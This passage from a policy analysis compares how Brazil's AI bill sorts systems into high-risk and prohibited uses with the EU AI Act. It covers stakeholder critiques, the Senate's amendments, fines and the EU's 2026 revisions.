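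The researchers classed 38 of the 110, or 35%, as potentially high risk. Health accounted for 17 of these, education for five, justice for four, and recruitment and administrative investigations for three each. Access to essential services, eligibility for essential public services, and biometrics accounted for two each. They found no examples for critical infrastructure, autonomous vehicles, crime analysis, migration or automated content.

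ITS Rio argues that if the sample reflects the market even partially, the bill would put a heavy burden on a third of the market, and notes that a similar European study found only 18%. But it acknowledges that the sample, which was 42% health and 25% agribusiness, does not follow the distribution of the market. The empty categories prove little either, because a search through a trade association and periodicals is unlikely to find the software that police use to analyse crime data.

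The study is more persuasive about the wording. It contrasts a tool that calculates radiation doses for cancer patients with one that helps doctors keep up with the medical literature. Both could count as aids to diagnosis or treatment, though a mistake by the first is far more dangerous. The June text covered health tools only where there was a relevant risk to people's physical and mental integrity, which would probably include the first tool and exclude the second. The jurists' version has no such condition. If it made all of the roughly 46 health initiatives high risk, and none of them were among the 21 non-health matches, the total would rise to about 67, or 61% of the sample.

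### Fixed list or case by case?

CIPL wanted the list to be a rebuttable presumption, so that a listed use would be high risk unless the organisation showed otherwise for its particular context. Its example is software that matches staff who volunteer for short assignments with tasks that suit their skills. Article 17 covers this software because it allocates tasks, even though nobody's career depends on it. CIPL would treat the prohibited uses similarly, but any exception would need the authority's approval.

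The volunteer example is convincing. But CIPL does not ask for the authority's approval where a use is merely high risk, so the company would apparently decide, and it has the same interest in avoiding the label here as in the preliminary assessment.

Senator Vanderlan Cardoso, in *Emenda aditiva ao art.14, do substitutivo ao Projeto de Lei nº 2338*, proposed a much wider exemption. A system would be high risk only if it determined the result, or access to an essential service, on its own. He compared AI to blades in a hospital, where a surgeon's scalpel needs strict rules but scissors for cutting labels do not.

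The comparison is a good argument against treating all health software alike, but it doesn't support the exemption, because a scalpel in a surgeon's hand doesn't determine the result on its own either. Under Cardoso's test, a bank could take its credit model out of the high-risk tier by having an employee sign each refusal, even if the employee always followed the score.

Ana Frazão, a member of the commission, defends the list in *Regulation of artificial intelligence in Brazil* (2024). She acknowledges the criticism that broad fields such as health and education can cover both too much and too little. But she argues that classifying each type of use or misuse would lead to endless disputes over interpretation, and that precaution is appropriate where harm might be irreversible. The commission considered leaving the classification out of the statute, which would have been more flexible but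 harder to interpret. It chose an initial list that the authority could update.

Her case for legal certainty is strongest for entries like credit scoring, which a company can easily recognise. It is weaker for health, where she wants a "precise and objective description" but the draft gives little more than the name of the field. Updating the list would not solve this, since Article 18 only allows additions.

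The Senate text is a partial compromise. Its Article 16 lets sector regulators list which specific uses within the statutory purposes are or are not high risk. The health regulator could exempt the literature tool and keep the radiation calculator on the list, and suppliers would not classify their own systems. The results would depend heavily on how quickly and independently each regulator worked.

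### What left the list, and who wants it back?

The April 2024 rewrite left credit scoring off the list of high-risk uses. On 8 May, Idec objected that credit scores are opaque to consumers and often discriminatory. It asked the Senate to add them to the list, but the Senate approved the bill without them.

The omission matters more in the Senate text than it would have in the jurists' draft, because Article 6 of the Senate text gives the rights to an explanation, to contest a decision and to human review only to people affected by high-risk systems. The teacher who was refused a mortgage would lose all three under the AI law, unless a regulator treated credit as an essential service. She could still request a review of an automated credit decision under the general data protection law, but that law does not guarantee that a person will carry it out.

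The Senate also dropped an entry on automated content from the June 2024 list and narrowed others. AI that helps judges investigate facts and apply the law is high risk only when it threatens individual liberties and the democratic rule of law, and systems for administrative work in the courts are excluded. The biometric entry now covers only emotion recognition, which the jurists had not listed separately, so software that matches faces without inferring emotions is not covered.

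Predicting whether a person will commit a crime moved to the prohibited list, but the high-risk list still includes AI used in administrative investigations to predict offences from personal profiles. An agency using such a system could argue that it is permitted, while someone under investigation could argue that it is banned.

Campaigners have asked the Chamber to reverse several of these changes. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025), a briefing for deputies, calls for the high-risk list to include credit scoring again and to add large-scale recommendation systems that aim to maximise the time people spend on a service, where these pose relevant risks to freedom of expression or other rights. The film recommender might then become high risk, though such a risk would be hard to show for an ordinary film catalogue. The coalition also wants to ban crime prediction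 by administrative authorities, and to ban emotion recognition except in supervised clinical use. It wants the high-risk list to be illustrative, the opposite of what Mendes described.

Data Privacy Brasil concentrated on the impact assessment. The Senate text had replaced the jurists' detailed method with a few minimum elements and left much of the rest to regulators. The organisation warned that waiting for each regulator to write its rules would delay enforcement and let companies in sectors with slower regulators escape scrutiny for longer. The method it proposed in September 2025 reproduces most of the jurists' Article 24 almost word for word. The organisation also wanted people affected by high-risk systems to have a right to take part in the assessments.

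The Chamber has not voted on any of these proposals. Leitão expects the technology companies to seek a thinner text that leaves risk classification to later regulation, an option the jurists rejected in 2022.

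## How does the classification compare with the EU AI Act?

Throughout their work, the jurists could read the AI Act that the European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed in April 2021. They did not have the final Act, which is now in force. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, rewrote much of the proposal before adopting it in June 2024. Readers therefore need the 2021 proposal to see what the jurists borrowed and the 2024 Act to see how the two systems differ today.

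### Borrowings from the 2021 proposal

Annex III of the proposal listed high-risk uses under eight headings. Twelve of the fourteen purposes in the jurists' Article 17 have a counterpart there, and some are close translations. The clearest example is item XII, on police analysis of crime data, which covers tools for searching large and complex datasets, related or unrelated, in different sources and formats, to find unknown patterns or hidden relationships. The proposal's entry on "crime analytics" had the same elements in nearly the same order.

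The vocabulary also suggests that the drafters worked from the Portuguese version of the EU proposal without always adapting it. Brazilian lawyers call a human being a *pessoa natural*, and most of the draft uses that term. But items XI and XIII of Article 17 use *pessoas singulares*, the term used in Portugal and in the EU's Portuguese documents, such as the European Commission's *Relatório adotado nos termos do artigo 112.º, n.º 1* (2026). Article 41, on supervised trials of new systems, uses the EU's *ambiente de testagem*, although the articles around it use *sandbox regulatório*.

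The jurists adapted some entries from the EU proposal. The proposal's entries on weighing evidence and predicting offences applied to the police, but item XIII of the draft law applies similar wording to administrative authorities, which would include tax inspectors. The jurists also left out the proposal's exemption for small firms that build credit-scoring systems for their own use.

The three bans in Article 14 match the first three in Article 5 of the EU proposal, but small changes altered their reach. The European ban on subliminal techniques required an aim to distort behaviour, while the jurists' version also covers techniques that have that effect without the aim. But the European ban covered harm to "another person", which the Brazilian one does not clearly do.

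The jurists' ban on social scoring is narrower than the one in the EU proposal. Under the EU proposal, a public authority broke the rule if its score led to either bad treatment in an unrelated context or treatment that was unjustified or disproportionate. The jurists turned these alternatives into conditions that must all be met, so the score has to be "universal" and the scoring "illegitimate or disproportionate". A city that used a housing-only score to deny families housing over trivial misconduct could have broken the European rule but not the Brazilian one.

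Article 15, on live biometric identification by the police, also has a European source, as does its requirement for a specific law. The EU proposal let each member state decide whether to allow such use, and required national rules first. It also required approval from a judge or an independent administrative authority, but in an emergency the police could seek it during or after the use. The jurists kept the requirement for a judge's approval but dropped the emergency clause, which makes their exception for crimes in progress very hard to use.

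The jurists copied their high-risk entry for crime analytics from the proposed EU AI Act. The Council deleted that entry from its own version of the Act, which it agreed on 6 December 2022, the day the jurists delivered their draft. The final Act also leaves it out.

### Was it a legal transplant?

In the letter that the Senado Federal published with the draft, the jurists wrote that the draft was not, and should not be, a "legal transplant" (a foreign rule moved into another legal system), because Brazil has its own political, economic and social circumstances. They credited this warning to several experts at their international seminar in June 2022.

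Health and autonomous vehicles, the two purposes with no counterpart in Annex III, are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the EU proposal dealt with both through product law. It classed AI as high risk if it was a product covered by listed EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and an outside body had to check the product before sale. Many medical devices meet that test. Cars have their own approval rules, and the EU planned to add the AI requirements to those later. The jurists did not adopt the product-law route, so they had to list health and vehicles themselves or leave both out.

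Omitting them would have left a serious gap. The European Commission later sorted 3,791 AI incidents from an OECD database, drawn mostly from media coverage worldwide, and judged that about 10% were likely to fall under product law. Most of those involved medical devices or autonomous vehicles.

The jurists' list of fields and the EU's product laws do not cover all the same systems. Software that books medical appointments may be high risk under the jurists' health entry, but in Europe it would not normally be a medical device. A program that controls a lift's emergency brake is high risk in Europe because of lift safety law, though it matches nothing in Article 17 of the Brazilian draft.

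The jurists' denial is hard to accept for the two lists but much more convincing for the rest of the draft. The rule against discrimination draws on an inter-American convention, the limits on fines come from Brazil's data protection law, and the chapter on public bodies has no close equivalent in the EU proposal. Borrowing can help companies that sell in both markets, since they can reuse some of their work, but it causes problems when a rule depends on something the borrowing country lacks, as the European list depended on product law.

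### How the adopted Act differs

The gap widened while the Europeans negotiated. The table compares the jurists' draft with the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024.

| | Jurists' draft | EU AI Act (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Banned for public bodies | Banned for public and private bodies |
| Emotion recognition at work and in education | Permitted with notice; high risk if used to evaluate workers or students | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
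| Untargeted scraping of face images | No specific rule | Banned |
| Live biometrics to find suspects | Crimes with a maximum sentence above two years | Listed serious crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years |
| Routes to high risk | Fourteen purposes | Uses in eight areas (Annex III), plus product law |
| Listed systems that pose no significant risk | Still high risk | Can be exempt under Article 6(3) |
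| Transparency | Notice duties for all systems | Specific duties for chatbots, synthetic media, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation |
| General-purpose AI | Supplier assesses the purposes indicated | Separate duties for model developers, with more for models that pose systemic risk |
| Changing the lists | Authority can add to both | Commission can amend Annex III uses; only legislation can change the bans |
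| Maximum fine | R$50 million per infraction, capped for companies at 2% of Brazilian turnover | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The maximum fines differ by much more than the percentages do. The Brazilian figure caps the fine for each infraction, however large the company. Under the EU Act, a multinational with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million for a prohibited practice. Other breaches of the Act carry lower limits, generally €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

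The exemption in Article 6(3) addresses a complaint that Brazilian critics also made, that a list catches harmless tools along with dangerous ones. A listed system can escape the high-risk label if, for example, it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a human assessment. A program that sorts job applications by date might qualify, but one that ranks the applicants would not. The exemption never applies to profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate people automatically, so a bank could not exempt its credit model by having an employee sign each refusal. CIPL's example, software that matches volunteers with tasks suited to their skills, might remain high risk in Europe too.

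The provider decides whether the exemption applies, so it has the same incentive to understate the risk as it would under the jurists' preliminary assessment. But it must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, so an authority can look for doubtful claims. This is less burdensome than the jurists' requirement to keep a record for every system, and probably more useful to a regulator, though it won't identify providers who wrongly decide that a system falls outside Annex III altogether.

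Brazil's authority would have more freedom to extend the lists than the European Commission has. According to its *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the Commission can add a high-risk use only within the eight existing areas, and only if the risk is at least equal to that of uses already listed. It can remove a use that no longer poses a high risk, provided that overall protection does not fall. Article 18 of the jurists' draft does not limit additions to existing areas or require a comparison with listed uses, and the authority can even ban a use that meets just one broad criterion. This allows a quicker response to new dangers, but it leaves a large political decision to an agency.

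The two texts differ on general-purpose AI partly because of timing. The jurists approved their report on 1 December 2022, the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The European legislators had another year to negotiate, and in that time they added requirements for the models themselves that apply regardless of how customers later use them.

### Rights and liability

The jurists' draft gives individuals broader rights than the Act does, and none of these rights depends on a system's risk grade. The jurists also wrote in their letter that they meant to protect people from both partly and fully automated decisions.

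The Act's right to an explanation covers only decisions that rest on certain high-risk systems and significantly affect someone. European data protection law adds rights to human review and to contest a decision, whatever the system's risk level, but in principle only when the decision is fully automated. The EU's Court of Justice has relaxed that limit by treating a credit score as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

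Suppose an estate agent rejects a tenant after consulting a screening program. Stakeholders told the European Commission that Annex III does not clearly cover tenant screening, so the tenant may have no right to an explanation under the EU AI Act. Under the jurists' draft, the tenant would have that right and could also ask for human review. The Senate text moved closer to the EU Act by reserving the stronger rights for people affected by high-risk systems.

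The two texts differ more sharply on liability, which the jurists tied to the risk grade, while the EU Act has no rules on compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in September 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. A revised product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. However, claimants generally have to show a defect, and the directive covers injury and damage to property or data, so it would not compensate someone wrongly refused a mortgage.

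The draft's liability rules in Article 27 have the same structure as a European proposal. In October 2020 the European Parliament recommended strict liability for operators of high-risk AI and presumed fault for the rest, but the EU never enacted this. The jurists do not name a model for the article in their letter, so it is unclear whether they borrowed the idea.

### What comparative studies found

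Bioni, Garrote and Guedes (2023), in *Key Themes in AI Regulation*, compared the bill with laws, drafts and guidelines from the EU, Canada, Chile, the United States and international bodies. They found broad agreement on banning some uses in advance and on regulating high-risk uses through a list that can grow. The main disagreement was over biometrics. They classed the bill's Article 15 as a moratorium, similar to the Council's version of the EU Act, while the European Parliament wanted a full ban. They also concluded that, of the AI bills then before Congress, only Bill 2338/2023 made progress in adapting the debate to Brazil.

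The similarities that Bioni and colleagues describe are easy to check against the texts. Their praise for the bill's Brazilian character deserves more caution, because Bioni coordinated the subgroup that wrote the bill's risk categories. Their study also predates the final EU Act. In a footnote, they suggest that the bill's Article 15 would rule out predictive policing, but Article 17 expressly permits, as a high-risk use, software that estimates a person's risk of offending.

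More surprisingly, they describe Article 17 as a list of examples, although Mendes had told the commission that it was not illustrative. If two of the people who wrote the draft could read its central list so differently, companies probably would have too. Annex III is clearer because a use is added only when the European Commission or the legislature amends it.

ITS Rio's *Matriz comparada de obrigações* (2024) suggests much less convergence. It counts 69 obligations in the Senate rewrite of June 2024 and 39 in the EU Act, and finds Brazilian parallels for only 13 of the 39. It also finds that the Brazilian text spreads most duties across everyone in the supply chain, while 38 of the European obligations apply to developers.

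That last contrast is useful, since shared duties can leave firms unsure who must do what. The totals are less reliable. ITS Rio called the work preliminary, and it matched provisions loosely. It paired the EU's right to an explanation with Brazil's right to prior information, and found no EU equivalent for Brazil's own right to an explanation. It also found no equivalent for the duty to label synthetic content, although Article 50 of the Act contains such a duty. The true overlap must be larger than 13. The count of 69 is also inflated because it includes the criteria for classifying systems, which are not obligations in themselves.

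### The European rules in 2026

The Act's original bans have applied since February 2025, but its high-risk rules have not yet taken effect. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed them. The duties for Annex III uses, originally due in August 2026, will now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. The European Commission proposed the delay so that technical standards and other support would be ready first. Brazil therefore cannot yet draw on European experience of how the high-risk duties work in practice.

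The same law banned "nudification" apps, which produce sexual images of real people without their consent, and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The bans take effect on 2 December 2026. They cover tools made to produce such material, as well as general image generators that can easily produce it and lack reasonable safeguards. Users break the rule only if they use a system to produce such material.

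The jurists' draft has the gap that this law closed. The European Commission concluded that the existing bans on manipulation and exploitation did not cover such tools, because they do not manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour. Article 14 of the draft has the same limitation. The Senate text bans systems that facilitate child sexual abuse material, but not those that make sexual images of adults. Fabricating such images has been a crime under Brazil's Penal Code since 2018, but that does not keep the software off the market.

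The European Union also widened an exception that lets developers and users of AI process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The conditions include security controls and later deletion of the data. A European city could use this exception to test its face-matching software for racial bias, whereas the jurists' Article 21 would make a Brazilian city wait for a specific law.

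The European Commission finished its first review of the two lists in May 2026. It had missed a deadline of August 2025, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*. The Commission found no immediate need for changes, except on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material, mainly because there was so little experience to judge by. Of the 547 responses to its consultation, slightly more than 10% proposed further bans and around 20% proposed additions to Annex III. The Commission counted respondents who skipped the question as satisfied with the lists, so these figures don't show how many actively supported them.

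One gap the European Commission decided to monitor is chatbots that offer emotional support or self-help therapy. Those that count as medical devices must meet the rules for those devices, and the most harmful may already be illegal, but the Commission found that most others match no use in Annex III. The jurists' entry for "applications in the health area" would probably cover many of them.
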